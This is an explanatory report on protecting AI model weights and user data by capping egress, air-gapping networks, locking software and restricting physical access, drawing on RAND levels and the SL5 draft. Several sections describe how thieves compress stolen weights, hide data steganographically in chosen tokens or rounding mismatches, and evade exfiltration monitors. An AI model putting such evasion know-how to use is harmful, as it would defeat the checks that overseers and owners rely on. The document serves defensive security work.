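# Security gains and operating costs of restricting network, software and physical access to AI servers

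## How an AI model is served and what the three restrictions are

Large AI models run on servers, mostly in data centres, and people use them over a network. Operators of these servers most need to protect the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights and has suitable hardware can run the model without its owner's rules or monitoring. The servers also process what users type, which may include a medical history or a company's source code, and produce answers that people act on.

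Three of the bluntest ways to protect these systems are cutting network connections, locking the software so that nothing new can run, and keeping people away from the hardware. These restrictions improve security up to a point, but they also make the service less useful, slower to patch or harder to repair. A military network may tolerate drawbacks that would make a public chatbot unworkable.

### The path of a request

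Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. The serving stack is all the software between a request and the model's answer, from the web gateway down to drivers and firmware.

A request first reaches the gateway. *Automated Dynamic AI Inference Scaling on HPC-Infrastructure* (2025) describes a simple example on a high-performance computing cluster, where the gateway checks the caller's key, looks up which machines are running the requested model and forwards the request. The answer returns by the same route. Filters may also inspect the prompt for misuse, such as a request for weapon designs or wording meant to make the model ignore its instructions.

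Traffic management comes next. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) describes a pipeline in which admission control accepts or rejects the request, a router picks a machine, and that machine queues the request. *RTP-LLM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, the engine that Alibaba uses across its businesses. It supports about 100 models and processes hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. The front end turns the prompt into tokens, then sends the prompt's length and some cache keys to a coordinator, which chooses a worker machine. The tokens themselves go straight to the worker.

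The accelerators in an AI server, which are GPUs or similar chips, do the model's calculations. They process the prompt first and then produce the answer one token at a time, running the model again for each token. They store intermediate results in a key-value cache, and the memory this takes limits how many users a machine can serve at once. Alibaba's engine spreads the cache over accelerator memory, ordinary memory and remote storage, so data derived from one user's prompt can end up in several places.

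The weights sit in accelerator memory too, normally unencrypted while the model runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that the computation needs full access to weights, inputs and outputs. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on data without decrypting it, was not yet practical at this scale. When the tokens come back, the front end turns them into text and streams it to the user. Output filters check for material the service should not release, and logs record some or all of the exchange.

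In an ordinary hosted service, with none of the three restrictions in force, quite a lot of people and systems can reach these steps:

| Step | What an intruder would find there | Who can normally reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Keys, prompts, answers | Anyone on the internet; platform engineers; the cloud provider |
| Input and output checks | Prompts, answers, filter rules | Safety engineers; users, by trial and error |
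| Router and inference engine | Tokens, load data, model settings | Engineers who deploy the code; update servers that supply parts of it |
| Accelerator memory | Weights and users' data, both readable | Host administrators; the cloud provider; driver and firmware vendors, through updates; repair staff |
| Logs | Account details, errors, often whole conversations | Support and security staff; outside logging vendors |

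An intruder can do the most harm in accelerator memory, and more people could intrude on a rented machine than its tenant might expect. *OpenPcc* (2026) points out that a provider who controls both hardware and software can read all inference data in plaintext, and that a cloud company hosting the provider's virtual machine can examine its memory. Cloud companies also have a control plane, a set of administration interfaces that let staff shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the control plane typically remains even where staff cannot log in to the virtual machine.

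The main technical answer is confidential computing, which runs the work in a hardware-protected area that the machine's own operator cannot read. The hardware also supplies an attestation, a signed proof of which software it is running. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should work on. The respondents ranked confidential computing fourth for importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights eighth, which suggests they think both still need work.

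### Three restrictions, each a matter of degree

An AI server's network access can range from an open internet connection to no outside connection. With an open connection, anyone can send the server traffic, and the server can connect to any address, for instance to fetch a software package. An operator can restrict traffic to a short list of permitted addresses and add an egress cap, which limits how much data may leave in a given time. Egress caps are well suited to protecting model weights because the files are much larger than the model's normal output. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, puts the weights of frontier models at terabytes, while a typical text answer takes up a few kilobytes. The strictest option is an air gap, which means there is no network path between a system and outside networks. People can still use an air-gapped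 model, but only from inside the isolated network.

The software scale measures how freely the serving stack may change. Without restrictions, it changes constantly. Guo and colleagues recount that Alibaba's engineers have overhauled their engine's architecture twice since 2023 because the old design no longer suited new models and tools. Each new model passes through six stages of readiness before it carries full production traffic, but some faults still appeared only under sustained load or across a large fleet. That is a good reason not to install every update the day it comes out. A cautious operator installs tested releases on a schedule. A stricter one uses allowlisting, which blocks all software except what someone has approved in advance. Under the strictest restriction, the machine runs only a single signed image, which is a complete copy of the approved software with a cryptographic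 signature, and staff must replace the whole image to run anything else.

Physical access can also be restricted to different degrees. In a shared data centre, the cloud company's technicians and contractors may all walk past the machines, and the tenant has little idea who they are. The tenant can pay for a locked cage or a separate hall, or build a guarded room that people enter only in pairs and without phones.

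An operator can set the three scales independently, but being strict on one and lax on another wastes money because an attacker would take the easier way in. For example, an attacker could walk up to a disconnected server in an unlocked cupboard, or reach an internet-facing server over the network even if it is in a vault. RAND, which lists 38 routes to the weights, likewise says that extra spending against malicious code does not make up for weak defences against intruders in the building or bribed staff.

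### What the restrictions protect

Security for an AI service has four goals: keeping the model's weights secret, keeping users' data secret, preventing tampering with the model, the prompt or the reply (integrity), and keeping the service working when people need it (availability). A restriction that helps with one goal can easily hurt another.

If a hospital moves a model from a vendor's cloud to a disconnected server in its own basement, patient records no longer leave the building, but the vendor's weights now sit in a building the vendor does not control. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat this as a standing conflict between the model's owner, the data's owner and whoever runs the hardware, because each has secrets to keep from the others or must prove that it cannot see theirs.

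Fixed software also has a drawback, because a signed image that keeps an intruder from swapping in altered code also keeps out the repair for a flaw the intruder already knows about. A guarded room makes it hard to plant a device on a server, but it lengthens the outage when a power supply fails at night. RAND recommends automated and manual monitoring of potentially malicious queries, which has a drawback too, because somebody will be reading users' prompts.

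### RAND's attackers and security levels

How much restriction is enough depends on who is attacking. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attacks in the category with the same number. The table lists the resources behind each category as reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a follow-up RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues. The other columns show RAND's 2024 measures that relate to the three restrictions.

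| Level | Attacker | Network | Software | Physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One amateur, several days, up to $1,000 | Commercial security products | Moderately frequent updates | Cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encrypted traffic by default | Frequent updates | Guards; restricted and logged visits |
| SL3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Secure cloud network; dedicated devices for weights | Very frequent updates; regular checks against a known-good copy | Guarded or locked at all times; sweeps for intruders and devices |
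| SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | Isolated weight storage; hardware limit on output rate | Strict allowlisting | More guards; no devices near the machines |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, with a state's help | Completely isolated network, except for production use | Only in-house or extremely reliable suppliers | Supervised access for everyone |

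The leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers their few highest-priority operations. Insiders are grouped with criminal gangs because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

The levels are cumulative, so the one at the bottom of the table requires both very frequent updates and complete isolation, which is an awkward combination. RAND lists the update rules under the organisation's wider network and the isolation under weight storage, so the two requirements don't directly contradict each other. But the machines that hold the weights also run software with flaws that need patching.

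RAND's claims also get weaker as the attackers get stronger. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach, and its experts disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 attacker. The report covers theft of weights but not tampering, outages or misuse of the legitimate service, so a high security level is little evidence of protection against those.

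Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two lowest levels to cause little disruption, the third to impose noticeable constraints, and the top two to change how the whole organisation works. They were writing about protecting research ideas, which are harder to contain than a file on a server, so protecting weights alone should be somewhat less disruptive.

### The SL5 draft standard

RAND described SL5 but gave little detail on how to build it. The SL5 Task Force took on that work. It describes itself in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page on the Institute for Security and Technology's website, as a project inside a non-profit, with participants from AI companies, data centres, chip providers and government. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026 as version 0.1. The acknowledgments name OpenAI's chief information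 security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, with the caveat that being named does not mean endorsement.

The draft is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Many of the controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in. One calls for double-door entry chambers at locations the organisation chooses, and the draft specifies every entrance and exit of the protected zone. An organisation that already follows the catalogue can therefore see what SL5 would add.

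The goal is for AI laboratories to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips with the right security features and a system for vetting staff. Its protection goals are broader than RAND's, covering integrity and availability as well as secrecy, and research and software as well as the weights. But its main intended user is a laboratory whose models do AI research internally. The network it describes has no outside connections, so it could not serve a public chatbot, and an inner "weight enclave" holds the machines that can read the weights.

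The draft by Thiergart and colleagues leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in incoming data, and whether long-distance links between sites can withstand a state attacker. According to *Guy*, a MATS profile of a co-author, the team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier laboratories.

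### Usability, patching and maintenance

The three restrictions make an AI service less usable and harder to patch and maintain. Lower usability means that users and operators give up things such as web search, remote work or quick answers. Patching means installing fixes on the machines. It is usually measured by the patch window, the time between disclosure of a flaw and installation of its fix on a given system. Maintenance covers everything else that keeps the service running, from finding faults to replacing dead hardware.

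The burdens of the three restrictions don't simply add up, because each restriction changes the burden of the others. Suppose an isolated system gets its updates on physical media, checking each delivery takes two days, and the guarded room opens for deliveries once a week. A fix that clears its checks just after the door closes reaches the machines nine days after it arrived. If the security team opens the room only once a fortnight, the worst case becomes sixteen days. With a network path into the room, the same fix would take two days under either timetable, so the delay added by the stricter door policy depends almost entirely on the air gap. Fixed software adds its own delay, because somebody has to build, test and sign a new image before the media can leave.

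The delay matters because attackers use old flaws. RAND cites the SamSam ransomware, whose operators broke into systems between 2015 and 2018 through flaws disclosed between 2010 and 2012. An air gap makes such flaws much harder to reach from outside, which may justify taking longer to patch, but it protects less against an insider or an infected delivery.

The same restrictions slow repairs. A vendor's engineer cannot log in remotely to diagnose a fault, and a visit may need an escort. Expensive accelerators stand idle in the meantime, and FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* says this lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack and recovering from it. At SL5, RAND would have the operator accept the loss by barring staff from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical production fault.

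## Capping how much data can leave

Of all the network restrictions, an egress cap changes the least for users, who can still reach the model from anywhere. It works because the model's weights are much larger than its answers. A model of 1 terabyte (TB) is as large as 500 million answers of 2 kilobytes (KB) each, so a cap high enough for the answers can be far too low for the weights. The cap also holds after an intruder takes over the AI server, as long as a separate machine enforces it and the intruder cannot reconfigure that machine.

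Ryan Greenblatt proposed such limits in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He thought a model might never generate more tokens in total than it has parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. The ratio of tokens to parameters was the main uncertainty in the proposal, and only the AI companies had the data to settle it.

### The time needed to steal a model

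A simple formula gives the time a thief needs:

t = E / (C × s)

Here t is the time the theft takes, E is the effective size of the weights (the smallest copy that would still be useful), C is the cap, and s is the share of the cap that the thief can use without anyone noticing. If E is 1 TB and C is 100 gigabytes (GB) a day, the theft takes 1,000 days when the thief can use 1 percent of the cap and 10 days when the thief can use all of it.

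RAND applies very low caps to a company's own researchers. At SL3, it wants even authorised staff to reach the weights only through interfaces that make copying hard. The interface behind a public service would accept only text and return only tokens or logits (the model's raw scores for possible next tokens). For fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), trusted researchers would get one function that runs data forwards through the model and another that carries corrections back. The security team has to check what repeated calls to each function could reveal, because a script could call a function that returns one weight until it had collected them all.

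Researchers often need more freedom than that, so RAND also suggests a server where they can run any code they like but which returns only 400 KB an hour. At that rate, sending out 1 TB would take about 285 years. The limit works out to about 890 bits a second, and RAND estimates that people read at most about 100 bits a second, so a researcher who only reads results would hardly notice it.

An attacker needs less data than the full file, though, because models still perform decently when each weight takes up only 4 bits. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises assuming that the weights are at most a tenth of their size in memory. That cuts the 285 years to about 28, which is still long enough.

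RAND's other example gives much less protection. Each approved researcher gets a monthly quota of 1 GB, and the operator allows perhaps 50 accounts. The table shows how long a theft would take if the thief could use the whole allowance, with a large public service (discussed below) for comparison.

| Cap | Time for 1 TB | Time for 100 GB, after RAND's discount |
|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour | 285 years | 28 years |
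| One researcher, 1 GB a month | 83 years | 8 years |
| 50 researchers, 1 GB a month each | 20 months | 2 months |
| Public service, 1 TB a day | 1 day | 2.4 hours |

If all 50 researchers used their full quotas, 600 GB a year would leave the server. RAND suggests keeping total output below 1 percent of the weights' size a year. For a 1 TB model, that is 10 GB, or about 17 megabytes (MB) a month for each researcher. An operator who sets individual quotas should therefore also cap the server's total output.

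### How small a stolen copy can be

A thief can probably shrink the weights by more than a factor of ten. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out that a thief, unlike an operator, doesn't need the compressed model to run quickly and can repair a badly damaged copy later with extra training. They grouped the weights into small blocks, replaced each block with the nearest entry in a shared codebook, and then compressed the remaining error the same way.

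On Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, this reduced the weights from 16 bits each to about 1.15. After retraining on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 percent of the original training data, the model scored 54.9 percent on a standard knowledge test, compared with 56.5 percent originally. A version that started with random weights and got the same retraining did no better than guessing, so nearly all the knowledge came from the stolen copy.

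The results for larger models are less clear. Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5 to 61.2 percent at 2.26 bits per weight, but it had only a twentieth of the retraining. For Llama-3-70B, Brown and colleagues measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and concluded that a 160-fold reduction may be possible, but they did not test whether the compressed model still worked. Sixteenfold compression seems a sensible assumption for planning, and hundredfold compression a pessimistic one.

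Compressing the weights sixteenfold would shrink 1 TB to about 62 GB. Stealing that much would still take nearly 18 years at RAND's limit of 400 KB an hour, but only about five weeks using 50 full quotas. Brown and colleagues also tried training a model so that its weights would be harder to compress, but the gain was 3 to 10 percent, too little to matter here.

### Why a public service is harder to protect

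An operator cannot set the cap below the amount of data its customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), a forum post, estimates that OpenAI sends out about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is about 1 TB. On those estimates, a cap alone would delay the theft of such a model by about one day.

This rough estimate starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. The post assumes that half were output, that OpenAI produces four times as much, and that a token takes 2 bytes. Those figures give 4 TB a day, so the published 1 TB seems to be an arithmetic error. A commenter working from Google's totals estimated 1 to 10 TB of output a day for each data centre, and a model size of 1 to 10 TB. Across those ranges, copying out a model under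 the cap would take between a couple of hours and ten days. At such volumes, a service probably generates more tokens within days than its model has parameters, so Greenblatt's hopeful guess no longer holds for the largest services.

Another commenter asked whether somebody would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Somebody would, as the respondent conceded. But nobody outside the companies knows what share of the traffic a thief could divert unnoticed, and the time needed rises in proportion as that share falls, so a thief limited to a tenth of the link would need ten days instead of one. The respondent added that a cap is easy to check because it takes only a couple of hundred lines of code or a narrow enough wire, whereas nobody can be sure that a monitoring system will catch an intruder.

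Brown and colleagues model a much more careful thief, who has opened 200,000 accounts on a service with 100 million daily users. The thief uses steganography, the hiding of one message inside another, to put data in a tenth of the bits those accounts receive. This takes up only 0.02 percent of the outgoing traffic. The table applies their assumptions to a 3.6 TB model.

| What the average user receives each day | Full weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
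|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

If only text can leave and the chance of discovery is 0.1 percent each day, a thief has about a 0.25 percent chance of stealing the full weights undetected, compared with about 83 percent for the compressed weights. The model is crude, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, because in it, a thief who takes more data is no more likely to be discovered.

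Even so, sending out images, speech and video undoes most of the cap's benefit. Brown and colleagues suggest running the models that produce them on separate machines, so that the servers holding the language model send out only text and can keep a cap sized for text. The image and video models would then have a looser cap and less protection.

### Compressing the answers

Compressing the answers would let the operator lower the cap without turning anyone away. Greenblatt suggested using a weaker language model as the compressor. Both sides of the boundary hold a copy of the weaker model, which predicts each next token of the answer. A token that the model rated as likely takes very few bits to send, and less likely tokens take more. The copy outside the boundary makes the same predictions, so it can turn the bits back into text.

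Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues measured how much chatbot text can be compressed. The compression program gzip reduces ordinary text to about 33 percent of its size. On real chatbot conversations, a general-purpose model reached 18 percent. Adding small add-ons trained for particular topics brought that to 9 percent, or 10 percent when the system had to choose the add-on from the prompt alone. Protection that would last one day without compression would last about five days with the general-purpose model and about ten with the add-ons.

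Asking the model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible before compression reduced answers to mathematics and coding problems to about 3 percent of their original size. At that ratio, a data theft that would have taken a day would take about a month, though the team estimates a more cautious 20 days. The user gets either the shorter answer or one that a second model has expanded.

The most extreme method sends ten bits, compared with about 18,000 for an ordinary answer to a competition mathematics problem. A small model outside the boundary drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it has set up an integral correctly. The large model inside answers each question with one bit, and the small model uses those answers to revise the draft. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because the large model's server can run its own copy of the small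 model to generate the same ones.

Ten bits per answer would extend a day to about 250 days, but the method is too unreliable to use. The questions let the small model solve 23 to 72 percent of the problems it had failed on its own in easier tests, and 7 to 38 percent in harder ones. On the easier tests, the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain came from making it check its work. The method fails when the small model's questions cover every step of a wrong approach but not the approach itself.

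Compression also slows a careful thief less than these figures suggest. It removes the predictable part of a text, but a message hidden in the choice of words is in the unpredictable part and survives. If compression cuts the traffic to a tenth, the hidden data makes up about ten times as large a share of what remains. In the formula, C falls and s rises to match, so the theft takes as long as before. Lossless compression therefore mainly defends against a thief who uses the link's full capacity.

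### Checking that the model wrote the answers

To stop the careful thief, the operator has to reduce s. Karvonen (2024) suggested an early method in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*. A second language model scores how surprising each outgoing text is, and the filter flags anything that doesn't read like normal output. The operator can tolerate many false alarms, because even if 1 GB of unfiltered data were let through every day, 2 TB of weights would take 2,000 days to leave. The filter has to run before any compression, because well-compressed text looks random.

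A thief can get past such a filter by hiding data in ordinary wording. If the model could equally well have written "big" or "large", the choice can carry one bit. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter check. A model picks among likely tokens using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can work out which token should have come next.

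In this design, the gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server takes a random sample and re-runs it on a trusted copy of the model. The server can check all the tokens of a finished answer in a single pass, which typically uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently as generating them one by one.

The check is imprecise because accelerators do not always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny rounding differences sometimes change which token is chosen. In experiments by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, about 2 percent of tokens could change this way, and a thief can hide a little data in them. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, the researchers limited the leak to under 0.5 percent of the traffic, with a false-alarm rate below 1 percent. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model through about 1 TB of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead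 of one.

That result depends on an uncompromised verification server, a log nobody can alter, and a sample the thief cannot predict. It also doesn't cover side channels such as message timing. The verification server needs the weights, so the operator has another copy to guard. This copy is somewhat easier to protect, since the server doesn't have to answer users quickly and can stay almost entirely disconnected.

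Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues left open how to combine evidence from many answers. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found at least one innocent mismatch in 41 to 87 percent of normal answers, depending on the model. When they set the 2025 method to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, it did so on every stream of normal traffic and missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seed. The hidden data was in tokens that the method classed as only suspicious. The 200-fold slowdown therefore depends on what the operator does about suspicious tokens.

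Their own method keeps a running score that starts at 1. The score rises when answers contain more unexplained mismatches than normal traffic does, falls when they contain fewer, and sets off an alarm at 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts. This guarantee holds only while the prompts and software resemble those used to set up the method, so an operator may have to recalibrate after changing its serving stack.

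The score caught every attack by a thief without the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and gave no false alarms. A thief who knows the seed can alter only the tokens that rounding errors might have changed, and some of these attacks went undetected. On Qwen3-30B-A3B the method missed a leak of 0.03 bits per token over 250 answers. If a service that sends out 1 TB a day leaked at that rate in every answer, it would lose about 1.9 GB a day. Stealing the full 1 TB would take about 17 months, and stealing a copy compressed sixteenfold would take about a month. But a large service produces 250 answers almost instantly, so longer monitoring might still catch the thief.

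### Anthropic's controls and the SL5 draft

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures the company introduced with the model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including "preliminary" limits on the data leaving the computing environments that hold the weights. Anthropic called these limits experimental and presented most of the other measures as established practice.

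Anthropic gave no figures, and the caps were evidently still too loose to stop a theft on their own, since the company expected to reach low enough limits "over time". The immediate benefit was that its engineers had to find out what data was leaving and why, which made unusual traffic easier to spot. Anthropic also saw the caps as preparation for keeping weights on air-gapped networks, which it said it might eventually have to do. These protections did not cover attacks by states that specifically target the company.

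Anthropic has since continued its public work on the subject through research. Its employee Keri Warr co-wrote both verification papers and the study of text compression. According to the commenter who worked from Google's totals, an Anthropic risk report of February 2026 still discussed securing "multi-terabyte" weights, so the size of the weights still helped defenders.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further and puts the cap in hardware at the boundary of the weight enclave. The hardware limits the transfer rate even if nobody detects the theft. Anything too large for the cap has to leave on encrypted physical media, which makes it hard to train one model across several sites.

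Thiergart and colleagues propose two ways to work under a low cap. The first is to move the systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary. The second is to process results inside and send out only what people need. The enclave could remove the model's reasoning and release only the final answer, or combine the results of many runs into a summary. It could also send out a plan for an experiment and leave the detailed work to less capable models outside. These methods suit a laboratory's internal research better than a chatbot, whose users want the whole answer. Anyone who wants to read the reasoning, for instance to find out why a model went wrong, would have to do so inside the enclave.

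The draft gives no number for the cap and leaves each organisation to choose one that suits the size of its model and the attackers it expects. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where it isn't, they call for other controls but don't specify them.

### What a cap costs

Much of the extra work falls on researchers. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, needs full access to the weights and so fails all of RAND's interface rules. Researchers have to either rewrite their tools to work through a restricted interface or go to an isolated network to use them. A cap also slows fault-finding. A 100 MB error log would take more than ten days to leave at 400 KB an hour, or use up a tenth of a 1 GB monthly quota. Engineers might also want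 a copy of a server's memory after a crash, but that copy can contain the weights, so the operator has good reason to block it.

A cap on a public service also has to allow for surges in demand. Suppose a service sends out 1 TB a day on average, but three times that rate at its busiest. A fixed cap set for the peak allows 3 TB a day, so a thief could use the spare capacity to take a 1 TB model in half a day without delaying any answers. A better limiter fixes the daily total but lets unused allowance build up for short bursts. The operator still needs to leave some margin in that total, because customers stop getting answers if demand exceeds it.

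The equipment is probably cheap. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, updated in April 2026, Cankaya studied devices that copy a data centre's traffic so that outsiders can check how it uses its computers. Installing them at the data centre's boundary would cost less than 0.01 percent of its price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data centre. Monitoring the much heavier traffic between the machines inside would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent. A tap only observes traffic, so a cap needs another device in the line, but that device would sit on the same few cables at the boundary.

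That device has to cover every route out, including the connections staff use for administration. It should also rewrite each message's addressing information and even out the timing of messages, because Cankaya warns that a thief can hide data in both.

### Small models and imitation

The cap does little to protect small files. A model with 30 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 15 GB, which a public service with a 1 TB daily cap could lose in about 20 minutes. Many organisations run a freely available model with a private add-on that holds the results of their own training and may be only 100 MB. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues estimate that an office sending out 1 GB a day could lose an add-on of that size in 2.4 hours. Passwords and encryption keys are smaller still. RAND warns that if much smaller models become dangerous to release, limiting the rate may stop being a workable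 defence.

A cap does even less against imitation, also called distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers and trains another model on them. The rival doesn't need to break in, and the cap has to let the answers through. Brown and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which the imitations usually fell well short of the original, but those results are old for this field. Researchers have also recovered the exact final layer of a model through its public interface.

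An operator can make a model harder to imitate by withholding its logits, which contain more information than the output text. The operator can also monitor queries, as RAND recommends, to detect and block suspicious patterns across many accounts.

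## Disconnecting the network and moving data across the gap

A bandwidth cap slows theft but leaves a connection that an intruder can use to send in commands or take out small files such as passwords. Disconnecting the network removes that connection, but new models, software and data then have to reach the servers some other way, often on a drive that somebody carries in. Nearly all the publicly known malware built to cross air gaps has travelled on such drives.

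### Four arrangements that people call air-gapped

Some operators call a server air-gapped when a firewall only stops it from opening outbound connections. Users can still send it requests and receive answers. The block hampers malware, which typically contacts its controller for instructions soon after it infects a server. But the block is a software setting, so an administrator can undo it by mistake.

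Others mean a private network that only the organisation's own machines can reach, through office cables, leased lines or an encrypted connection for remote staff. Strangers who scan the internet for vulnerable servers won't find one on this network, but an attacker who has taken over an employee's laptop can. The server may also still be able to reach the internet.

A data diode is a hardware link that carries data in only one direction. It can be as simple as an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. An inward diode lets the operator deliver updates without letting data out by that cable, while an outward diode lets out results or logs and blocks anything coming in. At SL4, RAND suggests an outward diode for monitoring logs, so that an intruder on the AI server cannot edit records that have already left it. Installing one diode in each direction recreates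 a two-way link, although each half is easier to inspect.

A system with no link at all is air-gapped in the strict sense.

| Arrangement | Attacks it removes | Attacks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked outbound traffic | Malware contacting its controller or downloading more tools | Attacks through incoming requests; data hidden in answers |
| Private network | Direct attacks by strangers on the internet | Hijacked staff accounts; infected machines on the same network |
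| Inward diode | Theft over the link; remote control that needs replies | Malicious files in deliveries; sabotage |
| Outward diode | Commands and malware arriving over the link | Theft over the link |
| No link | All attacks over a network | Infected drives, insiders, tampered hardware, radio and sound leakage |

An operator also has to check that the isolation works, because somebody may plug in the wrong cable or bring in a laptop with a wireless card. RAND recommends testing it from inside the isolated area with software that keeps trying to copy itself and reach a machine on the internet. Many classified government networks are tested this way. One expert told RAND that unintended communication happened about 300 times a year on such networks, though it is unclear whether that figure covers one network or all of them. An attacker can also provoke a connection by disrupting an important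 service and waiting for staff, in a hurry to repair it, to attach a debugging device to the isolated system.

### The network in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues describe two layers of isolation. In the outer layer, the SL5 Network, researchers write code and AI models run experiments in confined environments with few privileges. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, where training, inference and interpretability research take place. Code must be tested and signed before it enters an enclave, and nobody may write and run code interactively there.

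The outer network can cover several sites, so staff in a San Francisco office could work with a data centre elsewhere. The draft requires at least two inline encryptors in a row at each end of such a link. These devices sit on the cable and encrypt everything leaving the site. They must come from different suppliers, so that an attacker who knows a flaw in one company's device would still have to break the other's. The US National Security Agency calls this principle the "Rule of Two".

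The second encryptor adds another point of failure. If each device works 99.9 percent of the time and stops all traffic when it breaks, one device causes about 9 hours of outage a year and two in series cause about 17.5. Thiergart and colleagues list backups for such encryptors as an open question.

Each weight enclave has to fit within a single facility. A laboratory can have several enclaves but may not connect them directly over a network. The draft suggests, as a speculative example, that a laboratory could train one model at several sites by sending a courier between them once a day with the updates on encrypted drives. The courier could carry plenty of data, since 10 TB a day equals a constant 926 megabits a second. The problem is the delay, because ordinary training combines updates from all the accelerators every few seconds or minutes. Researchers would need a training method that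 works with one exchange a day.

The draft uses the term "air-gapped" loosely when it applies it to both layers. The links between sites may run through cables that outsiders can reach, in which case the isolation is only as strong as the encryption. The enclaves also exchange requests, answers and new code with the surrounding network, so an intruder already inside the outer network could attack an enclave through those interfaces, although the cap and the signing rules would limit the damage.

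### RAND's isolated room for researchers

RAND proposes a smaller version of the same idea at SL3, for researchers who find a restricted interface or a capped server too limiting. They work on a computer or network with no outside connection, where they can run any code on the weights and produce as much output as they like. Staff disable USB, Bluetooth and other external connections, and guards make sure no storage device enters or leaves the room. RAND would give at most 50 people this access, half as many as on the capped server.

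The arrangement relies on people being unable to carry much data out in their heads or on paper. That seems safe for weights, since a page of text holds about 3 KB and 1 TB would fill more than 300 million pages. But RAND expects that ensuring nobody carries a digital device will get harder over time.

RAND considers this a promising option for the most flexible research but says, without giving figures, that it costs more and is harder to scale. Much of the expense probably comes from equipment, because the room needs its own accelerators and other teams cannot use them when they are idle. A second office would need a second room, with its own guards and copy of the weights.

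At SL5, RAND expects all training, and at least the research that needs direct access to the weights, to move into a completely isolated network. Several people would have to approve any data leaving it, and no more than 50 GB could leave each month. Each disc or drive could hold no more than a hundredth of the weights, or 10 GB for a 1 TB model. A copy of that model compressed sixteenfold would still fit on seven discs and use about five weeks' allowance. The monthly limit alone would therefore not delay a thief for long, so the reviewers have to recognise stolen weights.

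### Bringing a model or software package in

Suppose a laboratory with an isolated network wants to use an open model that another company has published. A careful procedure combines ordinary software checks with the staging rules in the SL5 draft:

1. An employee downloads the model to a staging area, which is physically separate from the isolated network, along with any software the model depends on.
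2. A machine there computes each file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and compares it with the one the publisher gives. It also checks the publisher's digital signature.
3. Scanners look for malware, and other detectors look for adversarial content, meaning data designed to make an AI model misbehave.
4. A reviewer examines whatever the detectors flagged or could not process.
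5. Staff send the approved files through an inward diode or carry them across on a disc or drive.
6. A machine on the inside computes the hashes again and repeats the malware scan, preferably with another supplier's scanner.
7. The files go into an internal registry, the only place from which isolated machines may install software. The registry records where each file came from and who approved it.

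In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the laboratory also records which version of each detector screened which data, so that it can rescan old files when the detectors improve.

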